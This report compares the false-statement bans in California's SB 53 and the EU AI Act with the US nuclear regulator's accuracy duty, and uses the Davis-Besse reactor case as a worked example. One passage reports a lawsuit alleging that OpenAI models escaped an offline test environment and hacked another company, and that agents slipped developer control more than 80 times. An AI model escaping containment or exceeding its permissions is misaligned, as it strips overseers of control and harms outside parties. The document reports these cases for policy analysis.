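# Bans on False and Misleading Statements in AI Safety Laws, Compared with the Accuracy Duty on US Nuclear Operators

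## What these laws forbid and why regulators depend on companies' own accounts

Several recent AI laws penalise companies for what they say about safety, regardless of what their systems do. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars the largest of them from misstating how they follow their own safety frameworks. The wording appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The European Union's AI Act fines companies that give the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

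The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials, adopted a broader rule of this kind in 1987. *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* requires the information a reactor operator gives the agency, and the records it must keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The nuclear record is worth reading closely because the NRC has had nearly four decades to work out what that requirement means in practice, while AI regulators have barely started interpreting their own rules. The comparison has limits, however, because the NRC has inspectors on site and can take away a licence, and California's Attorney General has neither power over an AI company.

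### The company sees the fault first

A company that runs a dangerous machine knows more about it than anyone else. Its staff run the tests, read the gauges and write up the log, and they are usually the first to find out when a part fails. The regulator arrives later and learns much of what happened from the company's own documents.

Even the NRC, which watches nuclear plants unusually closely, inspects only a sample of their activities. According to its *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, the agency has stationed resident inspectors at every plant since 1977. They live nearby and keep an office on site, and specialists carry out another 10 to 25 routine inspections per plant each year. Inspectors choose which activities to examine based on potential risk, past experience and regulatory requirements.

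The Union of Concerned Scientists (2012), an advocacy group, guessed that inspectors look at perhaps 1 in 20 of the tasks at a plant. It scaled up the 846 "green" findings of 2011, the least serious of the NRC's colour grades, to suggest that inspectors might have made about 16,000 more had they examined everything. This scaling is unreliable because inspectors go where they expect trouble, so the tasks they skip probably have fewer faults on average. The 1 in 20 is also only a rough guess, but even if the true share were five times higher, inspectors would still not see most of the work at a plant.

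Even some of what the agency sees is the operator's own account. Plants calculate their own performance indicators and submit them every three months. The NRC's Enforcement Policy, which describes how the agency grades and punishes violations, treats even an accidental failure to report as important, because the agency and operators both rely on monitoring and auditing systems that depend mainly on complete, accurate and timely records. Wilful violations also concern the agency because its regulatory programme assumes licensees and their staff are "acting with integrity and communicating with candor". The NRC (2026) revised the policy with effect from February 2026. The proposed text, which the agency's chairman approved with some edits (Wright, *Notation Vote Response Sheet*), keeps both passages.

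AI developers hold a similar advantage over their regulators, although outsiders can probe a model once a company releases it, which they can't do with a reactor. Outsiders can't test a model that the company has kept to itself, watch what its systems do inside its own network, or tell from a published test result how many other tests the company ran. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) includes the California legislature's finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

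A lawsuit from November 2026 illustrates how regulators depend on companies' own accounts. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint takes that figure from OpenAI's own statement to Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing.

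The complaint also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the trouble because OpenAI has been neither open nor accurate about it. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and had published technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the Associated Press reported the suit. Whoever is right, a regulator can't tell from a company's reports alone whether the company has left any out.

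California depends heavily on what developers write because it has few other sources of information. SB 53 does not provide for inspections of developers' offices. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but that requirement was removed to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Employees can report what they know, with legal protection, and members of the public can report incidents to the state.

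### Two ways to write the law

The nuclear rule imposes an accuracy duty, which requires a company to make the information it gives a regulator, or keeps for it, complete and accurate, regardless of the speaker's intent. SB 53 contains a false-statement ban, which prohibits false or misleading statements about a named subject but imposes no general duty to be complete.

An invented case shows how much the two can differ. A chemical plant has two emergency pumps, and its engineers test both on Monday. Pump A starts in eight seconds, within the ten-second limit. Pump B does not start. In the monthly safety report to the regulator, the manager writes that pump A passed on Monday with a start time of eight seconds. The manager does not mention pump B or make any claim about the pumps as a pair.

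Every sentence in that report is true, but the report still breaches an accuracy duty, because a regulator relying on it to judge the plant's safety needed to know about pump B. It would breach a false-statement ban only if something in it led a reader to think that pump B passed.

That proviso matters. If the manager had written "Monday's emergency pump tests went well", or put pump A's result under the title "Results of all pump tests", a reader would have believed something false, and a ban on misleading statements could cover the report even though it never mentions pump B. The two forms therefore differ less than they first appear to, and lawyers will dispute borderline cases. But a manager who says little, and says it carefully, still faces more legal risk under the accuracy duty than under the ban.

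The ban also covers some statements that the accuracy duty does not. Suppose the manager sends the regulator a full report, including pump B, and then tells a local newspaper that both pumps passed. The regulator has complete and accurate information, so the accuracy duty is satisfied. But a false-statement ban that covers public statements would apply to the interview.

A ban on false statements and a duty to volunteer information can both backfire. The draft official notice attached to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1987), a memorandum recording the NRC's vote on the accuracy rule, proposed reserving the label "material false statement" for egregious cases. This was partly because most people equate the label with lying, and fear of it could stop them from handing over information. Several commenters thought a companion duty to volunteer significant safety information was so vague that cautious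 companies would flood the agency with paper.

The first of these dangers is the serious one for a false-statement ban. Under a ban alone, a company's safest course is to publish nothing, since it then makes no statement that could be false. Such a law also needs rules that require companies to disclose information, and SB 53 has them.

### What counts as material

Both forms use the word *material* to exclude trivial errors. Information is material if it is important enough to affect the decision or judgement of the person it is meant for. Misspelling an engineer's name in the pump report would not change anyone's decision, but reporting eight seconds when the true figure was eighteen would make the regulator think a failed pump had passed.

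The draft notice in Chilk's memorandum repeats a well-known test from a 1976 NRC decision against a Virginia utility: whether the information has a natural tendency or capability to influence the decision-maker. Because of the word "capability", it is enough that the information could influence a decision. A stricter test might require proof that the decision would have come out differently, or that the regulator relied on the error. Laws can also differ on whether the error must bear on physical safety or only on the regulator's ability to do its job.

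The choice of reader also matters. An NRC engineer would notice a wrong valve temperature that means nothing to a newspaper reader. Someone deciding whether to worry about a new AI model may care a great deal about one plain sentence in a press release that a specialist would skip.

Readers of SB 53 can misread "material" because the statute also uses the word to describe size. In the phrases "material risk" and "materially contributes", it means that a risk, or a model's contribution to a disaster, is large enough to count, and it does not describe anyone's statement.

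### The companies, the documents and the enforcers

On the nuclear side, the NRC regulates licensees, which are companies that hold one of its licences, for example to run a reactor. Its Enforcement Policy also uses the term for applicants and holders of certain NRC certificates. The agency may cite any of them for violations by their employees, contractors or vendors.

California does not license AI developers, so SB 53 classifies them by computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. According to the Assembly analysis, the revenue threshold was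 previously 100 million dollars.

Catastrophic risk has a long definition, and it matters because much of the ban hangs on it. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

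- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information the public could get in much the same form without an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Many real worries about AI also fall outside it, such as a chatbot giving one patient bad medical advice. The advice may do serious harm, but lying about that harm would not count as lying about catastrophic risk.

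The developers' statements mostly appear in two documents. The first is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The company writes the framework itself and must publish and follow it. Required topics include the thresholds at which the company would call a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally.

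The second is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it deploys a new model. Many companies already publish similar documents, called system cards or model cards, and SB 53 lets them use these as the report. Much of the required content is simple, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer writes these summaries too. It may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but it must keep the full text for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

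The California Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, enforces SB 53 through a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A civil penalty is money owed to the government for a breach, without a criminal conviction. In Europe, the enforcer is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their products.

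### Nine questions

Two laws can use almost the same words about false statements and still differ greatly in what they prohibit, depending on the answers to nine questions.

1. Whom does the law bind? It might reach the company alone, or its managers and contractors too, and a size threshold may let smaller companies off entirely.
2. To whom must the speaker make the statement? A filing with a regulator, a log that stays in the company's own cabinet and a post on its website are very different targets.
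3. What must the statement be about?
4. Do omissions count? The pump report turns on this one.
5. What makes an error material, and in whose eyes?
6. What state of mind does a breach require? The possibilities run from a deliberate lie through carelessness to an honest mistake. An enforcer who must prove what somebody knew needs emails and witnesses; one who need only prove that the number was wrong can often manage with the test log.
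7. What defence does the speaker have? This overlaps with state of mind, since a law can punish statements without proof of intent and still excuse a speaker who acted in good faith. It then matters a good deal which side has to prove the good faith.
8. Must the speaker correct an earlier statement that turns out to be wrong? A developer can describe a model accurately on release day and learn a month later that the model does something the tests missed.
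9. Who enforces the law, and at what price? A fine that would ruin a small company may be a rounding error for one with billions in revenue. The loss of a licence stops the business, whatever its size.

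## The nuclear rule on complete and accurate information

The NRC's accuracy duty is section 50.9 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.9). The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) gives the full text, which has two paragraphs. Paragraph (a) contains the duty to be complete and accurate. Paragraph (b) adds a duty, narrower than it looks, to volunteer bad news.

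### What a company tells the NRC, and what it keeps on file

Paragraph (a) applies to companies that hold a licence or have applied for one. It covers anything they provide to the NRC, whether the agency required it or they volunteered it.

The rule also covers spoken statements, but the NRC enforces it less strictly for them. The NRC acknowledges in its Enforcement Policy that people in conversation have no time to reflect or have a manager check what they say, so it normally takes no enforcement action over an honest mistake in an unsworn conversation. It may act, however, if the mistake was in significant information from a company official, such as facts offered to persuade the agency to hold off enforcing a requirement, or if the company had a transcript containing the error and did not correct it in time.

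Paragraph (a) also covers records that a statute, regulation, NRC order or licence condition requires the company to keep. A materially false entry in a required maintenance log is a breach even if the company never sends the log to anyone and no inspector reads it. Documents that no rule requires, such as an engineer's private notebook or a press release, are covered only if the company gives them to the NRC.

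Paragraph (a) applies regardless of intent, so a material typing error breaches it just as a lie does. The NRC considers intent later, when it decides how severely to treat the breach.

### Bad news that the company has recognised

Paragraph (b) requires a company to notify the NRC of information that the company has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security. The company must tell the head of the NRC's regional office within two working days of identifying the information. The duty does not apply to information that another NRC rule already requires the company to report.

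Because of the word "identified", a company breaches paragraph (b) only if it recognised that the information was significant and then failed to pass it on. If engineers find hairline cracks in a pipe and sincerely but wrongly conclude that they are cosmetic, the company has not breached paragraph (b), however serious the cracks turn out to be. If the engineers instead write a memo calling the cracks a threat to reactor cooling, the two days start from when they reached that view.

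This limit partly addresses the commenters' complaint about vagueness. Without it, the NRC could punish a company for failing to see what became obvious only later. But the limit also lets a company avoid reporting under paragraph (b) by not asking whether a problem is significant.

Other rules reduce that drawback. Operators must report specified kinds of event under 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73, even if they think an event is unimportant. The NRC normally cites a company that knew the facts but did not realise it had to report them, though not one that was unaware of the event. Under paragraph (a), if the company later described the cracked pipe to the NRC and left out the cracks, the description could also be materially incomplete, even though the engineers still believed the cracks were harmless.

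### From "material false statement" to a rule about accuracy

The rule grew out of an older, harsher-sounding provision in the Atomic Energy Act, the statute that gives the NRC its powers. That provision lets the agency revoke a licence or impose a fine over a "material false statement" in a licence application. Between 1968 and 1973, while seeking licences to build reactors at North Anna, the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) did not properly inform regulators about a geological fault at the site. A licensing board within the NRC found 12 false statements and imposed $60,000 in fines. *VEPCO at Fault* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975) describes the fines as part of the most severe penalties in the board's 13-year history. The Commission, the body that heads the NRC, later reduced the count to seven statements and the fines to $32,500. Everyone agreed that VEPCO had believed its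 statements were true, but the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the Commission's decision in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). The court accepted that silence on a major licensing issue could be a material false statement, and that the company did not need to know its statement was false. In 1987 the NRC adopted a separate rule for ordinary inaccuracy, and its Enforcement Policy still reserves the term "material false statement" for egregious violations.

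In the North Anna case, the Commission also clarified that information is "material" if a reasonable member of its staff should consider it in doing the job. It did not matter that an NRC appeal board had ruled, in a separate proceeding, that the site was stable despite the geological fault and that VEPCO could build and run the plant there without undue risk. An error can be material even if the plant is safe, because the regulator needs the facts to determine whether it is.

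The Commission gave honest expert opinion more protection. It cleared VEPCO on two charges about a consultant's opinion because the consultant sincerely held it and had investigated without negligence. The Fourth Circuit saw no sign that the Commission would excuse an opinion the speaker did not hold, or a false statement of fact disguised as an opinion.

### How the NRC grades an inaccurate statement

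The examples and base amounts below come from the August 2025 edition of the Enforcement Policy. The NRC's notice summarising the February 2026 revision does not mention inaccurate information.

Most violations at reactors do not lead to a fine. The NRC grades them by their significance for safety or security, and normally considers a fine only if they had actual consequences, such as a release of radiation. It handles inaccurate information separately, because a false report can prevent the agency from noticing a problem. It assigns these violations a severity level from I, the most serious, to IV, and considers a fine for levels I to III, so a plant can be fined for misdescribing a faulty valve even if the fault itself does not lead to a fine.

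The severity level depends largely on what the NRC would probably have done if it had known the truth. It also depends on whether the violation was wilful. The policy's main examples fit into a small grid:

| What the NRC would probably have done with the true information | No wilfulness | A licensee official acted deliberately or with careless disregard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the plant to stop work, or taken other immediate action | Level II | Level I |
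| Reconsidered a regulatory position, or opened a substantial further inquiry | Level III | Level II |

Level IV is for less serious violations. One example is a missing report that would only have led the NRC to widen its next routine inspection. Another is wrong data in the performance indicators that plants calculate for themselves, if the error hid a change from green to white, the next grade up. If it hid a change from green to yellow or red, the violation is level III.

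These examples guide the NRC but do not bind it. A company can also dispute how the grid applies by claiming that the truth would have changed little, since nobody can observe what the agency would have done with information it did not have. But the approach does keep penalties in proportion to the harm done to oversight. A large numerical error that would not have affected any decision is treated as less serious than a small one that kept a plant running when the NRC would have closed it.

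"Wilful" violations include those caused by careless disregard for whether information is complete and accurate, as well as deliberate falsification. A manager who signs a report without caring whether it is true can therefore make the company's violation wilful without knowingly lying.

The term "licensee official" generally covers anyone from a first-line supervisor upwards, as well as people who hold an individual licence, such as reactor operators. The NRC considers a person's actual responsibilities regardless of job title, along with their training, experience and any advantage gained from the violation. Rank matters less when someone deliberately withholds information. The policy's examples of this do not require an official to be involved, so a junior employee's silence could also be classed as level I.

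### Credit for correcting a mistake

The NRC generally takes no formal action if a company finds and corrects an error in its reports before the agency relies on the information or raises a question about it. Once either has happened, the NRC normally takes some action even if the company then corrects the error. The company therefore has a strong reason to check its reports soon after sending them.

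The policy also says that a citation is normally inappropriate if a statement was accurate when the company made it, new information later proves it wrong, and the company corrects it when that information becomes available. If the company discovers an error and does not correct it, the NRC may treat an innocent mistake as a more severe violation. If the company also recognises that the uncorrected information is significant, the NRC may issue a separate citation for failing to provide that information.

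### From a severity level to a sum of money

The base penalty for a power reactor is $360,000 at level I, 80 per cent of that at level II and 50 per cent at level III. The NRC then considers several questions and normally imposes no penalty, the base penalty or twice the base penalty.

When a company with a clean recent record commits a non-wilful level III violation, whether it is fined depends mainly on whether it corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. If it did, the NRC normally issues a notice of violation without a fine. If it did not, the company owes the base amount. A clean recent record means no severity level I, II or III violation or similarly serious action in the past two years, or since the inspection before last if that is longer.

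For violations at level I or II, wilful violations at level III, and violations by companies with a recent record of violations, the NRC also considers who found the problem. A company normally pays nothing if it found the problem and fixed it properly, the base amount if it did only one of these, and double the base amount if it did neither. The NRC can raise or lower these amounts, but no fine for a single violation may exceed the daily maximum set by law.

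That maximum is $372,240 per violation per day. The NRC raised it from $362,814 in January 2025, in *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). A government shutdown prevented officials from producing the October 2025 inflation figures, so the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The policy's $360,000 base still reflects the older maximum, rounded down, and the NRC may use slightly higher amounts.

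Since the maximum is so close to the level I base, doubling has its full effect only at level III:

| Severity level | Base penalty for a power reactor | Twice the base | Most the NRC can impose for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $360,000 | $720,000 | $372,240 |
| II | $288,000 | $576,000 | $372,240 |
| III | $180,000 | $360,000 | $372,240 |

To apply the steps to the earlier example, suppose the two emergency pumps are at a nuclear plant with a clean recent record. The manager reports pump A's successful test to the NRC but leaves out pump B, which failed to start. This was an honest mistake, because the manager was using a log sheet with a page missing. If the NRC had known about pump B, it would have opened a substantial further inquiry but not ordered a shutdown.

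This is a level III violation, with a base penalty of $180,000. The outcome depends on what happens next:

- The manager notices the missing page the next morning and sends a corrected report before anyone at the NRC has relied on the first one or asked about it. The NRC generally takes no action.
- An inspector finds pump B's result in the test log two weeks later. The plant corrects the report at once, works out how the page went missing and checks its other reports for the same fault. The NRC normally issues a notice of violation with no fine.
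- The inspector finds the result, but the plant corrects only that one report until the NRC presses it to look further. The plant normally owes $180,000.

Now suppose the manager knew about pump B and left it out on purpose. Because the manager is a licensee official, the violation moves up to level II and the base penalty becomes $288,000. Even with the plant's clean record, the penalty now also depends on who found the problem. The plant gets no credit on that point, because an inspector found the problem and the plant could easily have found it first. The plant owes $288,000 if it then responds well. If it responds badly, the penalty doubles to $576,000 but is capped at the maximum of $372,240.

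The NRC may also fine a company for each day that a violation at level III or above continues, if the company knew about it and had a clear opportunity to correct it. Ten days of fines for the uncorrected pump report could total about $3.7 million. NRC staff would have to consult the Commission before proposing daily fines.

Even that is a modest sum for a company that owns a power reactor. The NRC keeps fines moderate so that they don't put a company out of business or make it harder for the company to run its plant safely. To stop an activity, it orders the licence suspended or revoked. It may do this in serious cases where a company's failure to correct or provide information casts doubt on its trustworthiness. The NRC can also act against individuals under a separate rule on deliberate misconduct, 10 CFR 50.5, and the Justice Department may bring criminal charges.

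### The same duty in other nuclear rules

The NRC's 1987 notice, *Completeness and Accuracy of Information*, lists twelve parts of the agency's regulations that the change affected. Several other parts now contain nearly the same words as section 50.9, including 10 CFR 72.11, which covers the storage of spent fuel, and 10 CFR 55.9, which binds the individual operators who work the reactor's controls. Section 55.9 requires these operators to provide complete and accurate information, but it does not require them to volunteer significant information.

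Newer licensing rules repeat both duties in 10 CFR 52.6, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (eCFR). This section applies to combined licences, which cover both building and running a plant, and to companies that seek approval for a standard reactor design before anyone has chosen a site.

The most recent version is 10 CFR 53.070, in Part 53, an alternative set of rules for licensing commercial plants, including designs that do not use ordinary water-cooled technology. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, and the Bloomberg Law article *US Unveils New Reactor Licensing to Streamline Nuclear Buildout* (2026) calls it the NRC's first new framework for approving reactors since 1989. The agency wanted Part 53 to be more flexible than the older rules, but it kept the accuracy duty almost word for word. It also kept the two-day deadline and the limit to information the company itself has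 identified as significant.

The NRC's *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* notes that the 1987 rule did not address vendors and other contractors that send information to the NRC without holding or seeking a licence. In 2013 a petitioner asked the agency to hold them to the same standard. According to RadWaste Monitor, a trade newsletter, the NRC accepted the issue for rulemaking in 2015 but gave it low priority and eventually dropped it. In the relevant vendor reports, the agency had found only one case of bad information with safety significance that a 1999 rule had not already addressed. A plant is still responsible for a contractor's error if it passes the error on, so this gap in the rule matters most when the contractor deals with the NRC directly.

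### What the 2025–2026 overhaul has changed

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations. The overhaul has so far left the accuracy duty largely intact. The NRC's copy of section 50.9 from October 2025 lists no amendment since 1987, and the version for combined licences still contained both duties in August 2026.

The accuracy duty could change. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed new requirements for almost every stage of a plant's life, from design approval to decommissioning. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal does not change the law until the NRC adopts a final rule, so the accuracy duty remains in force for now.

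NRC staff put the changes in the February 2026 revision of the Enforcement Policy out for public comment in December 2020, more than four years before the executive order. Commissioner Crowell, who voted on the revision, wanted severity levels to follow the risk of the underlying problem more closely (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, 2025). If the NRC took that idea far enough, it would penalise a false statement about a minor fault less severely, even if the statement had misled the agency. But Crowell also agreed to keep the existing policy on wilful violations and on those that impair NRC oversight. More revisions may follow, because the Commission told staff in November 2025 to bring forward policy changes arising from the executive order, according to *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

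In February 2026, the NRC's acting enforcement director told staff that they could choose not to cite certain failures to make non-emergency reports under a related rule, 10 CFR 50.72 (Pham, 2026, *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002*). Paragraph (b) of the accuracy rule might not cover these failures, since it excludes information that another rule already requires a company to report. That exclusion seems to apply even when the NRC decides not to enforce the other rule, because the reporting requirement still exists.

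The larger change is a cut in inspection resources, which the Commission has approved at about 38 per cent for safety and 50 per cent for security, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The law firm argues that the plants' safety performance is high and that operators and industry bodies deserve some of the credit. Even so, the NRC will rely more on what companies report, and its inspectors will have less time to check those reports against the plants' own logs.

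## Davis-Besse: false answers about reactor inspections, 2001-2006

In 2005 the NRC proposed its largest single fine to date, according to its *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). The fine was against FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran the Davis-Besse plant on Lake Erie near Toledo, Ohio. In autumn 2001 the NRC wanted the reactor shut for inspection by the end of the year. FENOC sent the agency a series of letters that overstated how thoroughly its staff had already inspected the reactor, and the NRC let it run about seven weeks past that date. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

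### The lid that nobody had fully seen

Davis-Besse's uranium fuel sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The vessel's lid, or head, is 6.5 inches thick, and 69 nozzles pass through it to carry the rods that control the reaction. The water contains boric acid, which also slows the reaction. The vessel is made of carbon steel, with a stainless steel lining on the inside. If the acid leaks out, it corrodes the carbon steel. These details and most of the chronology below come from the opinion of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Geisen*, which the NRC (2010) attached to one of its filings.

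The NRC had known since the early 1990s that the nozzles could crack, but it assumed any leak would become obvious before it became dangerous. In 2001 staff at Oconee, a similar plant in South Carolina, found cracks that ran around the nozzles instead of along them. A nozzle cracked this way could break off and shoot out of the lid, letting cooling water escape through the hole, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The only outward sign at Oconee had been small "popcorn" deposits of boric acid, which are easy to miss on a dirty lid.

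On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent operators Bulletin 2001-01, which required them to describe their inspections of the past four years, including anything that had blocked the view of the bare metal. High-risk plants, including Davis-Besse, had to inspect by 31 December or justify running longer. FENOC wanted to wait until April 2002, when the plant was due to refuel, because stopping earlier would waste fuel and money.

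FENOC's staff had never seen the whole reactor lid. They inspected it by pushing a camera through 18 small openings around the edge, but the camera could not reach the top. In 1996 the engineer in charge, Prasoon Goyal, estimated in a written report that he had seen 50 to 60 per cent of the surface. He suggested cutting access doors, but FENOC did not cut them. By 2000 boric acid deposits were so thick that the camera would not fit through five of the openings. Workers sprayed the lid with hot water and knocked off chunks of the deposits with bars, but left considerable deposits near the top.

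Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of that cleaning, had placed a hold on restarting the reactor until the lid was clean. David Geisen, the design engineering manager, lifted the hold on the grounds that the cleaning would be finished before the restart, but the reactor restarted with the cleaning unfinished.

But a plant work log from April 2000 recorded that staff had cleaned the lid "without deviation", and another report recorded that they had removed the deposits and found no damage underneath. In its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), the NRC found that staff had in fact cleaned only part of the lid and inspected only that part.

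### What FENOC told the NRC

Siemaszko's first draft of the reply to the bulletin claimed that staff had inspected 95 per cent of the nozzles in 2000. Goyal questioned the figure, and Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". When Rodney Cook, the contractor coordinating the reply, asked what "majority" meant, Siemaszko said 90 per cent. Goyal objected to that figure too. He was uncomfortable approving the final letter because it misrepresented how thorough the inspections and cleaning had been, but he eventually signed the approval sheet.

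The letter went out on 4 September 2001. The NRC later identified four inaccurate or incomplete passages in it by comparing them with the plant's own records:

- FENOC wrote that the two-inch gap above the centre of the lid did not impede a proper visual inspection. Its internal reports recorded that staff had only a limited view of the top.
- It listed no obstacles to seeing the bare metal, although the bulletin had asked for them. Boric acid had covered much of the metal in 1998 and 2000.
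- It reported "some accumulation" of boric acid in 2000, and did not mention the signs of corrosion in its photographs and video.
- It wrote that staff had detected no visible evidence of nozzle leakage. They could not see all the nozzles, so they had no basis for this.

The last statement was arguably true if read narrowly, since staff had not recognised any leak from a nozzle. But it was misleading because a reader would assume that staff had been able to check for leaks.

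The NRC was not satisfied, and on 28 September it urged FENOC to shut the plant down before the end of the year. Geisen then took a larger part in the discussions. On 11 October he and other managers showed the NRC slides, including one with the claim that every nozzle had been verified free of popcorn deposits using video from 1998 or 2000. Geisen realised straight after the meeting that the videos did not cover every nozzle, and decided to correct the mistake in a later letter.

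The correction introduced a new error. On 17 October FENOC gave the NRC lower figures for 1998 and 2000, but claimed that the 1996 inspection had covered nearly every nozzle. Melvin Holmberg, an expert witness for the government, later went through the videos nozzle by nozzle and found far fewer:

| Inspection | Nozzles FENOC claimed to have viewed, out of 69 | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles visible well enough to meet the bulletin's standard |
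|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 figure mattered most because FENOC argued that if the nozzles were sound in May 1996, no crack could have started before then. It said that a crack would take seven and a half years in the worst case to grow beyond a safe size, so the reactor could run safely until late 2003. But the 1996 video did not show 18 of the nozzles, so it could not rule out an older crack in any of them. Four of the five nozzles that turned out to be cracked were at the very top of the lid, where the camera could not reach.

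On 30 October FENOC sent photographs of the lid. Geisen wrote the captions, which called pictures from 1996 and 1998 "representative", but the selection left out the larger piles of boric acid. On 8 November he showed NRC staff excerpts from the inspection videos. Allen Hiser, an NRC official who was there, testified that Geisen held the remote control and fast-forwarded between sections. He also recalled that Geisen said, "if you think this tape is bad, the 2000 tape is even worse", but did not play it. Geisen testified that he had shown the whole of the 1996 video. Hiser did not know whether Geisen had meant to skip the worst parts.

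### How the answers affected the decision

The NRC still wasn't convinced, so in late November FENOC offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 instead of in April, inspect every nozzle, and replace the lid at the first opportunity. The NRC agreed on 4 December. In its approval, it cited all of FENOC's letters but described the new commitments as integral to its finding, so the false answers were only part of what persuaded the agency.

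The NRC later concluded that it would have acted immediately to shut the plant down if it had known about the leak, but honest answers might not have revealed it. FENOC maintained that its staff had blamed the deposits on leaking joints above the lid, a familiar problem at Davis-Besse, and had not realised that a nozzle was leaking. If that is right, the NRC would have learned from accurate letters only that staff had seen no more than a third of the nozzles in 2000. Even so, the agency would probably have insisted that the plant shut down in December, because it was already pressing for a shutdown when it believed that staff had seen about two-thirds.

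The plant shut down on 16 February as agreed. In March, workers found a cavity in the lid by chance when one of the cracked nozzles moved. The Department of Justice compared the cavity's size to that of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through the carbon steel and left only the stainless steel lining, which was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick.

The extra seven weeks probably caused little of this damage, since the NRC judged that the corrosion had taken years. The false cleaning records from 2000 may have done more harm, because they made the reactor's lid look clean, and the reactor then ran for 21 months with acid on the lid. The accuracy duty covered these records because NRC rules required FENOC to keep them.

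### What the company paid

Only a small part of the $5.45 million fine was for inaccurate information:

| Violation | Fine | Breach of the accuracy duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor with a prohibited leak | $5,000,000 | No |
| Inaccurate records of the 2000 cleaning | $110,000 | Yes |
| Failing to find the cause of the deposits | $110,000 | No |
| Failing to follow the plant's own corrosion procedure | $110,000 | No |
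| Inaccurate answers to the bulletin | $120,000 | Yes |

The fines for the two accuracy breaches came to $230,000, about 4 per cent of the $5.45 million total. ISHN's *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine*, a trade-press article, attributes all $450,000 of the smaller fines to bad information, but $220,000 of that was for poor maintenance and follow-up. The NRC rated both accuracy breaches at severity level I. It gave FENOC no credit for finding or correcting them, but could not double the fines because of the daily maximum.

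The NRC could have fined FENOC about $75 million for the leak itself by counting every day of operation. It chose $5 million because it aims to deter violations more than to punish them, and because FENOC had already suffered heavy losses. According to ISHN, the repairs kept the plant shut for two years and cost $600 million, so the total fine was less than 1 per cent of the cost of the outage.

The NRC cited two other sets of inaccurate records but imposed no fine for them. One set included a July 2000 report in which the plant's quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the lid was thoroughly cleaned.

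In *Reply to a Notice of Violation*, FENOC's president, Gary Leidich (2005), agreed to pay the fine in full and admitted that the cleaning records were misleading, but denied that the answers to the bulletin broke the rule. The company argued that its letters were accurate when read together, that it had given the NRC all relevant information before the December decision, that the NRC had not been misled, and that any misleading passages came from "communication by committee".

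This defence had some basis, because by October FENOC had told the NRC that staff had not viewed 24 of the nozzles in 2000, but the true number was 46. The later letters also can't have corrected the earlier ones if they were false themselves, and a jury eventually convicted Geisen over two of them.

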